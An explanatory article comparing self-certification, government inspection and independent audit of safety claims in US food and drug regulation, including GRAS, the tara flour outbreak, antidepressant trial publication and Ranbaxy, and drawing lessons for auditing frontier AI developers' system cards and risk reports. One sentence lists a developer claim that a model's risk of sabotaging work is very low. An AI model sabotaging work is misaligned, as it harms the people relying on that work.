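# Self-certification and independent audit of product safety claims, in drugs, food and advanced AI

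## What is the difference between self-certification, inspection and independent audit?

Self-certification, inspection and independent audit are three ways to support a claim that a product is safe. Under self-certification, the maker judges its own evidence and declares that the product meets the standard. In an inspection, government officials with legal powers examine a site, its records or its products. In an independent audit, a body outside the company examines evidence, records or practices against a standard and reports a conclusion. American drug and food regulation uses all three, sometimes for a single product. Governments and companies now have to choose which to use for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Developers publish safety claims about their own models, and outsiders mostly work from what the developers choose to release.

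### Claims, evidence and standards

A safety claim states that a product, or the way people make or use it, keeps a stated harm below a stated level. An example is "These tablets contain less than the permitted trace of the contaminant." "Our tablets are safe" hardly qualifies, because it names no harm or level, so nobody could say what finding would count against it. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true, such as laboratory results, factory records or counts of people who fell ill. A standard is the requirement used to judge that evidence. Assurance is the grounds that someone outside the company has for believing the claim. A careful firm may sell a safe product but give no assurance because it shows its data to nobody.

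A badly chosen standard can make even careful testing useless. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not give buyers confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however well the cord is tested. Carnahan and Phelps also distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter. An auditor who checks a pipe against the design standard can confirm that it was made as prescribed, but has to trust that a pipe made that way will withstand the pressure.

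In self-certification, the maker decides whether it has met the requirements. The steps are much the same whoever takes them. Somebody examines the product or process, decides whether the evidence meets the requirement and issues a public statement saying so. Many schemes also repeat the checks at intervals to keep the statement valid. Self-certification need not mean worse evidence, because a manufacturer may base its declaration on tests by an outside laboratory.

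The international standard for the vocabulary of this work is ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines verification as confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Many safety claims need both. An auditor can verify that no animal in a study fell ill, but can only judge whether it is reasonable to infer from the study that no customer will.

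### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC sorts checks by the checker's stake in the product. The product's provider carries out a first-party check. Someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, carries out a second-party check. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

Some of the standard's examples differ from everyday usage. A consultant who performs internal audits under the company's control still counts as first-party. Regulators who enforce consumer protection law count as second parties, along with purchasers and consumer groups, because they represent the people who use the product. Writers on AI tend to use "third-party" more loosely, for anyone outside the firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for instance, counts tests by British and American government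 institutes as third-party assessment. On a farm, an audit is second-party if the supermarket that buys the lettuce controls it, even when an outside firm sends the staff.

After a check, a first-party statement that a product meets the requirements is called a declaration, and a third-party statement is called a certification. The vocabulary has no term for a second-party statement. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. According to Carnahan and Phelps, industries generally rely on a supplier's declaration when a failure would carry little risk, when there are suitable penalties for selling a bad product, or when the product can be removed from the market. They write that certification may give more confidence because certifiers are required to be free of commercial and financial pressure, though the requirement doesn't guarantee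 that they are.

### Four questions behind the word "independent"

In ISO/IEC's terms, independence is freedom from someone else's control, while impartiality is objectivity about the result. An audit firm with its own owners, offices and staff may be independent and still favour a client whose renewal it needs next year. A reader who sees "independent" on a certificate therefore still has to ask who produced the evidence, who judges it, who chooses and pays the judge, and whether the judgment comes before or after the product goes on sale.

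The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges new drugs independently of the companies that develop them, but it relies on evidence those companies produce. The company runs the laboratory work, the animal studies and the successive phases of human trials, then compiles the data and analysis into an application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The FDA reviews the results, but says it "does not develop or test products itself". As an exception, it also tests individual production lots of certain biological products.

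The arrangement is reversed for children's products in the United States. Makers must send samples to an independent laboratory for testing, but the maker or importer then issues the certificate based on the laboratory's results.

Who chooses the experts matters even when they are well qualified. A food company that wants support for its view of an ingredient can convene a panel of qualified scientists to evaluate it independently, and the FDA has published advice on how to do this well, but the company still picks the panel. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

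Whether a product is checked before or after sale determines who has to prove their case. Under premarket review, a product stays off the market until a regulator accepts the evidence for it, whereas a product checked only after sale stays on the market until somebody makes a case against it. In 1914 the Supreme Court held that the government could not ban bleached flour containing nitrite residues without showing a relationship between the additive and the alleged harm. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a US government report on AI, favoured making developers prove their claims throughout a system's life. Some of those who sent comments to the agency wanted the government to license high-risk models before release. Others feared that licensing would protect large established companies, and one group pointed out that audits before release may miss how a system behaves once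 people use it.

### Document, process, product, outcome

Checks also differ in whether they examine a document, the production process, the finished product or the outcome when people use it. American infant formula undergoes nearly all of these checks. According to the FDA, a manufacturer must send in a submission at least 90 days before it markets a new formula, and the agency reviews the submission for safety and nutrition. Officials inspect every formula factory at least once a year, and they also collect and analyse samples. If formula that has left the factory turns out to put babies at risk because it lacks a required nutrient or carries bacteria, the manufacturer must recall it.

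Documents, factory visits, product tests and outcomes each have limits as evidence. A reviewer who reads a company's documents learns what it wrote down and whether its argument is consistent, but a false entry can be consistent too. A factory visit shows only how the production line runs that day. Product tests are more direct, but Carnahan and Phelps point out that inspecting a sample generally supports a conclusion only about the items inspected or the lot they came from. Outcomes matter most in the end, but evidence of them arrives late. In 1989 the FDA recalled over-the-counter supplements of L-tryptophan, an amino acid, after investigators linked the tablets to an outbreak of a painful blood and muscle disorder. By 1990 health officials had confirmed more than 1,500 cases and 38 deaths.

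### Five regimes compared

The table compares five American arrangements on these questions. GRAS, in the first row, stands for "generally recognized as safe", the legal category that exempts a food substance from premarket approval. USDA is the US Department of Agriculture.

| Regime | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | Who chooses and pays the judge | Before or after sale | Main object of the check |
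|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared food ingredient (GRAS) | The company, largely from published science | The company, sometimes with an expert panel | The company | Before, with no government approval | Document |
| New drug | The company, through its own trials | FDA | The law names FDA; taxes and industry fees pay | Before | Document |
| Drug factory | Company records and inspectors' observations | FDA | The law names FDA; taxes and industry fees pay | Often before approval, then at intervals | Process |
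| Meat plant | Inspectors' own examination, plus plant records | USDA | The law names USDA; taxes pay, and plants pay for overtime | Before the meat leaves the plant | Product and process |
| Privately audited produce farm | Farm records and the auditor's visit | A private audit firm | Usually the farm, often because a buyer demands an audit | Usually once a season | Process |

In both the food ingredient and new drug rows, the company supplies the evidence, but the company itself judges whether a food ingredient is GRAS, while the FDA judges whether a new drug is safe. The GRAS standard is no lower on paper, since a company that relies on scientific studies needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as for an approved additive, according to FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*. In the drug factory row, the FDA inspects factories but does not approve them as such. A factory's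 registration with the agency does not imply approval of anything either, though people often misread labels and advertisements as saying so.

### How US law reached this mix

Congress built these regimes in stages, mostly after a scandal or a poisoning. In 1906 it passed the Food and Drugs Act and the Meat Inspection Act on the same day, following disclosures about filthy packing plants, poisonous preservatives and worthless patent medicines, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. The first act banned adulterated and misbranded goods from interstate trade, but makers didn't need permission to sell. The USDA, rather than the FDA, still regulates meat. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people, many of them children. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that new drugs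 were safe before marketing them and gave officials the power to inspect factories. But a company could still start selling 60 days after it filed its application unless the FDA objected, as Clarke explains in *50 Years*. In 1958 Congress required makers of new food additives to show that they were safe, but exempted substances that experts generally recognize as safe. Congress amended the drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to clear for the American market, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. A new drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval and proof that it worked. The same law established manufacturing standards and gave the agency more access to production records, according to the FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's legal history.

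Within four years, Congress both ended the rule that let companies sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object and created a route for food ingredients that requires no filing at all. In August 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a proposed rule that would make companies notify the FDA when they conclude that an ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS). Public comments are open until December 9. The National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) points out that companies could still sell without waiting for an answer. Private farm audits developed outside these statutes, largely because supermarkets and other buyers made them a condition of purchase.

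### System cards and risk reports

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make their safety claims mainly in two kinds of document. A system card is released with a model and describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. A risk report is a periodic argument that the developer's models pose a stated level of risk. Typical claims are that a model's biology skills fall below a danger threshold, that misuse filters run on all the traffic they should cover, or that the risk of the model sabotaging work is very low.

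The developers write both documents. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards often cite outside benchmarks and findings, and that some of the outsiders had access to non-public information. But developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work. In conformity assessment terms, a system card is a first-party declaration that sometimes includes third-party evidence.

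Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for a stricter process, in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, and at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

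## What does a food company vouch for when it declares its own ingredient safe?

A food company that declares an ingredient "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) vouches that the ingredient will not harm people who eat it as intended, and that qualified experts already know this from evidence they can all look up. An ingredient supported only by unpublished studies does not qualify as GRAS, even if the studies are excellent and the ingredient is safe.

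### How an ingredient becomes GRAS

In 1958, Congress defined "food additive" very broadly. The term covers any substance that can reasonably be expected to end up in food or affect its characteristics, even indirectly (Hahn, Fawell and Hannah, 2026, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification requirement*). Food that contains an additive counts as adulterated unless the FDA has issued a regulation covering that use. Taken literally, the definition would have required regulations for vinegar and baking soda, so Congress added an exemption for substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

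The exemption applies to a particular use of a substance. The FDA has affirmed that caffeine is GRAS in cola-type drinks but concluded that it is not GRAS in alcoholic drinks.

A company can establish general recognition of safety in two ways. For a substance that people ate before 1958, it can point to a substantial history of consumption by a significant number of consumers. For anything newer, it needs scientific evidence. "Safe" means a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the substance is not harmful as used. According to FDA's toxicology memo *Regulatory status and review of available information pertaining to tara protein/flour* (2024), meeting this standard requires evidence about a whole population eating the ingredient over a lifetime, including pregnant women and young children where relevant. The substance's safety must also be common knowledge among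 experts in the field. Companies usually show this with peer-reviewed papers, and unpublished data can only support them.

Suppose a company wants to put a new plant protein into frozen meals. It works out what the protein contains, estimates how much of it people will eat, collects the published studies and judges whether they are enough to show that the protein is safe. It may ask a panel of outside scientists for an opinion, though many companies don't. If the company concludes that the protein is safe, it can start selling the meals the next day.

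The company may then send the FDA a notice setting out its reasoning. The agency proposed this voluntary system in 1997 and made it final in 2016. If FDA reviewers find no fault with the notice, they reply that they have "no questions". Otherwise they can write that the notice gives an insufficient basis for the conclusion, or stop their evaluation if the company asks them to. A "no questions" letter does not affirm that the ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS), and the FDA says it can withdraw the letter later.

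Flavourings have a separate process, in which a standing panel sponsored by the flavour industry's trade association judges their safety. The panel has judged more than 2,700 flavourings since the 1960s, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013). Food manufacturers generally accept its decisions. The FDA receives them but does not review them, and the panel does not publish its reasoning or the safety data.

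### What happens when nobody files a notice

If the company sends no notice, nobody outside it has to check either of its claims. No official sees how the company identified the substance, how much it assumed people would eat, or which studies it relied on or left out. No one checks who sat on the panel, or whether the company evaluated the ingredient at all.

GRAS claims must rest on public evidence that any toxicologist can read, but to check a claim, a critic first has to learn that a company is using the ingredient, in which foods and at what dose. In 2011 Neltner and other researchers estimated that manufacturers had cleared about 1,000 of the more than 10,000 substances allowed in food without telling the FDA. According to *Tara Flour*, a post by the Environmental Defense Fund, under 1% of new substances went through the full additive petition over two decades.

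The FDA can still examine an ingredient after it goes on sale. Its public list, *Post-market Determinations that the Use of a Substance is Not GRAS*, has 16 recent entries, including kava, melatonin and cannabidiol, though the agency warns that the list is incomplete. The agency has rarely asked to see a company's own reasoning. Neltner and colleagues found one case between 1997 and 2012. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people, the FDA asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had concluded that this use of caffeine was GRAS, and none had.

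### Who makes the judgment

For the notices that companies do send, Neltner and colleagues recorded who had made the safety assessment. They read all 451 that the FDA had posted from 1997 to 2012, and an outside contractor rechecked a random 15%. Employees of the manufacturer had made 22.4% of the assessments, employees of a consulting firm 13.3%, and expert panels the remaining 64.3%. The manufacturer or its consultant had picked every panel.

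The 290 panels were small, with 3.5 members on average and never more than seven. Of the 216 scientists who served, ten filled 43% of the seats, and one of them sat on 128 panels. More than three-quarters of the panels included at least one of those ten.

Neltner and colleagues called financial conflicts of interest "ubiquitous", and urged the FDA to require notice of every GRAS conclusion along with the financial ties of whoever reached it. Food scientists objected. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* defended an emeritus professor of toxicology who was often chosen for this work and had been editor in chief of a respected journal in the field. The critic argued that the researchers should have been pleased to see someone so experienced doing it. Neltner and colleagues had already acknowledged that a regular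 panelist knows the criteria well, but they doubted that companies lacked alternatives, because the Institute of Food Technologists had certified 1,200 food scientists. A certified food scientist need not be a toxicologist, however, so that figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

The professor's distinction addresses doubts about competence, but not whether someone who is invited dozens of times can risk disappointing the people who invite them. Private auditors have the same problem. Neltner and colleagues looked at who employed the assessors and did not re-examine the science, so their study can't show that any panel got an answer wrong. They also say that a conflict of interest does not prove a biased decision. Their method may overcount employees, because they credited an assessment to the manufacturer's staff whenever an employee had signed a notice that mentioned no panel.

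A larger limitation is that the sample contains only companies that chose to submit their evidence to the FDA. These companies were probably more confident in their evidence than those that did not submit it, and the study could not gather comparable data on the latter.

### Tara flour

In late April 2022, the American company Daily Harvest began distributing a frozen meat substitute called French Lentil + Leek Crumbles. One ingredient was tara flour, made from the seed germ of a small tree native to Peru. Tara gum, which comes from the same seed, is a well-established thickener, but the flour had no history as a food ingredient in the United States.

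Customers began to report stomach pain, jaundice and dark urine. Daily Harvest started a recall on June 17, after about 28,000 packs had gone out, according to FDA's *Investigation of Adverse Event Reports* (2022). By October the agency had received 393 reports from 39 states, roughly one for every 70 packs, although some may be duplicates. The reports included 133 hospitalizations and no deaths. Among 17 patients whose liver injuries specialists studied in detail, symptoms typically began about five days after the meal.

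Investigators first looked for contamination. *Recent Use of Novel Data Streams During Foodborne Illness Cluster Investigations* (Bazaco, Carstens and colleagues, 2025) describes the search without naming the company. The FDA ran chemical and microbiological tests on opened and sealed packs from patients' homes and on undistributed packs from the warehouses, and found nothing significant. Several inspections in the United States and one abroad produced no evidence of contamination either. The crumbles contained only what the label listed, according to *Ingesting Risk*, an excerpt from a medical journal article posted by CHLPI, a Harvard Law School centre.

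Daily Harvest publicly identified the tara flour as the cause. A smoothie from another company, Revive Superfoods, that contained the flour also drew reports of illness, including two published cases of liver injury. Researchers gave mice a large dose of baikiain, an unusual amino acid in the flour, and saw signs of liver damage within hours. They suggested that some people may be genetically more sensitive to it. Another team found the metal gadolinium in a sample of tara flour and suggested accidental contamination instead. Neither explanation is settled. The Harvard excerpt describes the flour as the most likely cause, but FDA (2024) stated that it had found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak. The agency accepts that the crumbles made people ill but has not attributed the illness to any ingredient.

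The FDA did not need to prove that tara flour had caused harm in order to act. In the bleached flour case of 1914, the government lost because it could not connect the additive to any harm. Under the 1958 law, a lack of evidence for safety is enough. FDA toxicologists searched two scientific databases for tara flour and found 30 distinct publications, none of which supported its safety as a food. Some were about tara gum, and at least one was about a fruit-fly protein nicknamed Tara. During the outbreak investigation, the agency had also learned of a rat study, but its doses were too low and it was too short. The study was also unpublished, so it could not have been the basis for a GRAS conclusion anyway. In an April 2024 memo, nearly two years after the recall, the toxicologists concluded that the flour was not GRAS and was therefore an unapproved additive. The agency posted the memo that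 May.

It is unclear whether anyone ever declared tara flour GRAS. *How food companies sneak new ingredients past the FDA*, from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, notes that there is no public evidence of it. Harrison and Smith (2026), in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, write that the FDA found no indication that the firm had reached such a conclusion. The firm may therefore never have self-certified the flour, and the roughly 393 people who complained could not tell whether it had skipped that step or had done a careful evaluation and kept it private.

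### Which check would have caught it?

A factory inspection would probably have missed the problem, since inspectors who looked for one found nothing wrong. Routine tests for bacteria, pesticides or heavy metals would have missed it too. Both kinds of check look for departures from the recipe, and the suspected ingredient was part of the recipe.

A literature search was the cheapest check and the one most likely to have worked. Anyone who ran the FDA's search before the launch would have found no safety studies of the flour, and an honest assessor could not then have declared it safe. The company could have run the search itself, so the case is stronger evidence against unverified self-certification than against the GRAS standard.

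CSPI's *FDA declares tara flour unsafe two years after outbreak* argues that premarket approval would have protected consumers. Such a requirement would at least have kept the flour off the market until someone had done proper studies. It is harder to say whether those studies would have revealed the danger, particularly if only some people are susceptible.

A compulsory notice would have protected customers less if the company could sell the product while the FDA reviewed it. Under the timetable the FDA now proposes, its staff would have 45 days to decide whether a notice was complete enough to review, and up to 360 more to review it. Daily Harvest distributed the crumbles for 50 days, so sales could have ended long before the review did.

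### The 2026 proposal

The FDA cites tara flour as one reason for changing the system. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), a proposed rule published on August 11, would require a notice for the use of any human or animal food substance "purported to be GRAS". Companies would still decide for themselves whether a substance is GRAS, and could start selling before sending the notice. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the agency acknowledges that it has no authority to require approval first.

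The proposal would close some gaps in the voluntary system. A company that asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice would no longer meet its obligation. A company that relied on confidential safety data would have to explain how experts could generally recognize the ingredient as safe without seeing that data. Notices and replies would go into a public database, except for material exempt from disclosure. Flavourings cleared only by the trade association's panel would also need notices.

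The penalty for not submitting a notice is weak. The FDA does not propose to treat a missing notice as a violation in itself or as grounds for deeming the food adulterated. It would consider the omission when choosing which ingredients to review once they are on the market. Hahn and colleagues point out that the proposal does not address the legal status of an ingredient without a notice.

Ingredients already on sale would get a streamlined route, open for one year after the rule took effect. The company would name the substance, describe its uses and levels, and show that it was already on the market. It would not have to send any safety data or explain why it considers the substance GRAS. The FDA would publish the entry without reviewing it, but could later demand a full notice or an additive petition. The route would therefore disclose which older ingredients are in use, but not the evidence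 for their safety. That distinction also matters for any scheme in which AI developers notify a government about their models.

The FDA's proposed rule is not yet binding. Comments close on December 9, and if the agency then adopts the rule as proposed, companies would have to submit full notices starting about 20 months after the final version is published.

### Objections from both sides

Consumer groups and their allies have long wanted more than disclosure. CSPI complains that some companies may do no safety review, and that the FDA cannot make them show that they did one. Harvard law professor Broad Leib (2024) adds that the agency has no formal approach for reviewing substances already in the food supply. The proposal would help with CSPI's complaint only where companies comply, and the streamlined route would give the FDA a list of older substances without the means to judge them.

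Lawyers for the food industry doubt that the FDA has the authority even to make companies submit GRAS notices. In 2016 the agency agreed that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require them, though it left open whether it might have the power anyway. It now relies on its duty to identify and regulate additives, and on a general power to make rules for the law's "efficient enforcement". Harrison and Smith concede that courts have upheld binding rules under that general power. But those cases concerned standards that Congress had told the FDA to enforce, such as sanitary conditions, while GRAS is an exemption. Congress has also required notices in other parts of food law, but never for GRAS. AGG, another law firm, expects a significant legal challenge in *Self-GRAS No More?*. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has asked Congress for additional authority, which would be the surest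 way to settle the matter.

The practical case for leaving the judgment to companies is the volume of filings the FDA would otherwise have to review. The agency expects 2,418 streamlined submissions for human food alone, more than five times the number of full notices Neltner and colleagues found in about 15 years. It also expects 98 additional firms a year to send notices, and wants to extend its maximum review from 270 to 360 days to cope. It has also lost many staff. The FDA has been overwhelmed before. When it required notice of label claims about how a product affects the body's structure or function, the filings piled up, and Harrison and Smith report that it now keeps them in a database where staff rarely review them. An older system in which the FDA itself affirmed that substances were GRAS also took considerable resources, according to Mondaq's *Generally Recognized As Safe* (2026).

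Cost is a weaker objection. The FDA estimates that a full notice takes 180 hours to prepare and puts the total cost at $10.5 million to $11.7 million a year. Harrison and Smith suspect the true cost is well above that, but even then it would be modest for a national food industry.

Their strongest criticism is that companies with good evidence and a reputation to protect would file notices, while those with the weakest evidence would have strong reason not to. The FDA could hold a missing notice against an ingredient only after learning of the ingredient some other way. A public database might still help, because a meal company could look up a supplier's new flour and refuse to buy it if there was no entry.

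The number of ingredients is a good reason not to have officials review every one, but a poor reason to leave them unaware of what is on sale. Harrison and Smith themselves suggest a basic registry, with legal protection for companies that choose to submit full scientific notices. If Daily Harvest or its supplier had complied with such a scheme, the FDA would have known that tara flour was going into food, but not that there was no published study showing it was safe to eat.

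## What does a drug regulator check itself, and what does it take on trust?

Unlike tara flour, a new drug needs the FDA's approval before anyone can sell it. The agency evaluates the company's evidence itself but verifies only part of it and takes the rest on trust.

### From the trial plan to the pharmacy

Consider an imaginary antidepressant on its way to market. The table lists the stages at which the FDA could find something wrong with it.

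| Stage | Who produces the evidence | What the FDA does | What the FDA still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial plan | The company | Receives the plan before the trial starts | That the company will follow it |
| Trials | The company, through doctors at many hospitals and clinics | Takes no part | That the doctors record what happened |
| Results | The company | Repeats the analysis on data for each patient | That the data match the patients |
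| Trial sites | Records at the sites | Inspects a few | The sites it does not visit |
| Factory before approval | The manufacturer's records | Inspects, or relies on an earlier inspection | That production will stay the same |
| Factory after approval | The manufacturer's records and batch tests | Inspects at intervals and tests a few products | Nearly all the batches |

The trial plan, or protocol, states how many patients will take part, for how long, and which result will count as success. For an antidepressant, that might be the fall in patients' scores on a depression questionnaire after eight weeks. Because the company commits to one measure in advance, it can't later try twenty and report the best.

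When the trials end, the company submits data on each patient as well as the averages. FDA statisticians can then repeat the analysis and see, for example, how the company counted patients who dropped out. This can reveal a mistake or a choice of method that favors the drug, but it may not reveal an invented patient, because made-up data can look as plausible as real data.

Inspectors therefore visit some of the places that ran the trials. McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025), who work at the FDA, reviewed 2,836 of these routine visits in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*. The agency typically picks only a few sites per application and normally tells them in advance. It gives each inspection one of three grades: "no action indicated", "voluntary action indicated" for faults the site should correct itself, or "official action indicated" for serious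 violations. From 2017 to 2023, 81.2% of the visits received the best grade and nine visits, or 0.3%, received the worst. Field investigators had recommended the worst grade for 26 sites, but headquarters staff, who weigh how much a violation affects patients and the reliability of the data, lowered 18 of those.

The 0.3% is reassuring about the sites that inspectors saw, but it is weak evidence of how often sites falsify data, because McGuire and colleagues left out inspections that follow a complaint. Those inspections normally come without warning and account for most of the worst grades.

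The FDA inspects factories separately. Inspectors who visit before a drug is approved verify that the manufacturing data in the application are authentic and judge whether the factory can make the drug as promised, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDA may skip this visit if the factory has already passed an inspection for a similar or more complex product. Once the drug is on sale, the agency ranks factories by risk and inspects those near the top. In fiscal year 2019, it had about 4,200 factories to monitor and carried out about 1,700 inspections.

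### The same trials in FDA files and in journals

Antidepressants offer an unusually direct measure of what independent judgment adds, because there are two accounts of the same trials. To win approval, companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, whose reviewers record their conclusions about each one. Doctors read about the trials in medical journals. Erick Turner and other researchers compared the two accounts for 12 drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008).

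The companies had run 74 trials with 12,564 patients. FDA reviewers judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials that the reviewers judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, and three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have found that 48 of them (94%) appeared successful, whereas the FDA's reviewers judged 51% of the 74 trials positive.

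The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. Researchers measure a drug's effect as the difference in outcomes between patients who took it and patients who took a placebo, relative to how much outcomes vary from patient to patient. The average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or editors had rejected them, so the gap cannot be attributed to company dishonesty alone. The gap also did not separate good drugs from useless ones, since the FDA approved all 12. Independent review gave a more accurate picture of how well the drugs worked and how often they failed to beat a placebo.

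Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half the trials positive, 15 out of 30, and journals had published all 15 accurately. Journals had also accurately published seven of the 15 negative trials, compared with four out of 37 for the older drugs by the researchers' new count. Six negative trials never appeared. The other two appeared only in a combined paper, which reported a positive result after handling dropouts by a different method from the planned one. The exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

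One of the newer drugs, vilazodone, had two positive trials and five negative ones. The FDA saw all seven and approved the drug. A doctor searching the journals would have found only the two positive trials.

The FDA's advantage here came in large part from receiving protocols before trials start. A company therefore can't hide a study that went badly from the agency or change the measure of success afterwards. A professor with the same training as the FDA's reviewers who read only the journals would have overrated the drugs. Turner and colleagues think public registration of trials, which journals began to demand in 2005 and Congress required in 2007, probably explains much of the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have contributed.

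Both papers are about whether the drugs worked, but Turner and colleagues mention their earlier research on harms, in which they found that published reports of serious side effects in the older trials were often incomplete and inconsistent with FDA information. Some harms are too rare to show up in trials of this size, no matter who analyzes the data.

### Why the pass mark has to reflect what approval is worth

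Vilazodone's record raises an awkward possibility. A company that runs enough trials will get a positive one by luck. To guard against luck, the FDA relies on tests of statistical significance, a practice whose history Kennedy-Shaffer (2017) traces in *When the Alpha is the Omega*. The customary threshold is 5%, which means that a drug with no effect would still pass about one trial in 20. (The usual form of the test counts flukes in both directions, so only about half of them would favour the drug. The examples below ignore this.)

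Whether a 5% pass rate for worthless drugs is strict enough depends partly on how much a trial costs and how much approval earns. Suppose that a trial costs $50 million and approval earns the company $1 billion. A company that knows its drug is worthless has a one-in-20 chance of approval, which is worth $50 million on average. That equals the cost of the trial, so the company breaks even. If approval earned $2 billion, testing the drug would bring an average profit of $50 million, which would give the company good reason to run the trial. The regulator could remove that profit by cutting the pass rate for worthless drugs to 2.5%.

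Tetenov (2016) turned this into a general rule in *An economic theory of statistical testing*:

highest pass rate that deters worthless drugs = cost of the trial ÷ gain from approval

Tetenov put this figure at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last before approval. By that estimate, the customary 5% is stricter than necessary. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) uses a different model, in which 5% fits the median revenue in three drug markets fairly well. Neither estimate is very reassuring for a best-selling drug, which can earn many times the average or the median.

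*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates et al., 2022) emphasises that the pass mark also influences who applies. In its example, a trial costs $10 million, and 5% of worthless drugs pass along with 80% of effective ones. A company can then expect to profit from testing a worthless drug if approval would bring in more than $200 million. If the regulator cuts the pass rate for worthless drugs to 0.5%, that threshold rises to $2 billion.

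Even when the test is equally strict, the chance that an approved drug works depends on who applies. If half of 100 applicants had effective drugs, about 40 effective drugs and two or three worthless ones would pass. If 95 of the 100 drugs were worthless, nearly five of those would pass and only four effective ones, so more than half of the approved drugs would do nothing.

The danger grows when a company can try again cheaply. In the example of the $50 million trial and the $1 billion prize, a worthless drug needs 20 attempts on average to pass. If every attempt costs $50 million, the company spends $1 billion to win $1 billion and only breaks even. If each attempt after the first costs $5 million, 20 attempts cost $145 million and the company comes out $855 million ahead. To make a $5 million retry unattractive, the regulator would have to cut the pass rate for worthless drugs to 0.5%.

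Repeating a trial until one succeeds misleads a regulator only if it ignores the failed attempts. The FDA sees the failures, and for decades it usually expected two positive trials. A worthless drug would pass two trials in a row only once in 400 times. Rerunning a test on an AI model generally costs far less than a clinical trial, so an AI regulator modelled on the FDA would also need to know how many attempts came before a pass.

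Some statisticians would instead change what a company gains by passing the test. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that under an ordinary test, only the size of the market limits what a dishonest company can earn, however weak its evidence. Under the alternative, a "statistical contract", the company pays to enter, and stronger results allow it to sell more. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the idea to experiments that change course as results come in. The FDA doesn't limit sales this way, and it is hard to imagine it restricting how many patients can buy a drug according to the strength of the evidence.

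The models simplify a good deal. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) warns that real companies' motives may be more complex than those in its equations. A company rarely knows for certain that its drug is worthless, and it has a reputation to lose. The models also assume that the company runs the trial and reports what happened. A company that makes up its results can pass every time, at almost no cost.

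### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories was a large Indian maker of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. On May 13, 2013, its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges over drugs from two of its Indian factories. It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). The seven counts included selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and making intentionally false statements to the government (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*, 2013).

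Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which measure how a drug holds up over time under heat, humidity and light. A manufacturer needs these results to justify an expiry date. IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million* reports that Ranbaxy admitted misleading the FDA about such tests in 2006 and 2007. Staff had run some of the tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. An FDA reviewer reading the submitted dates and results has little chance of noticing this.

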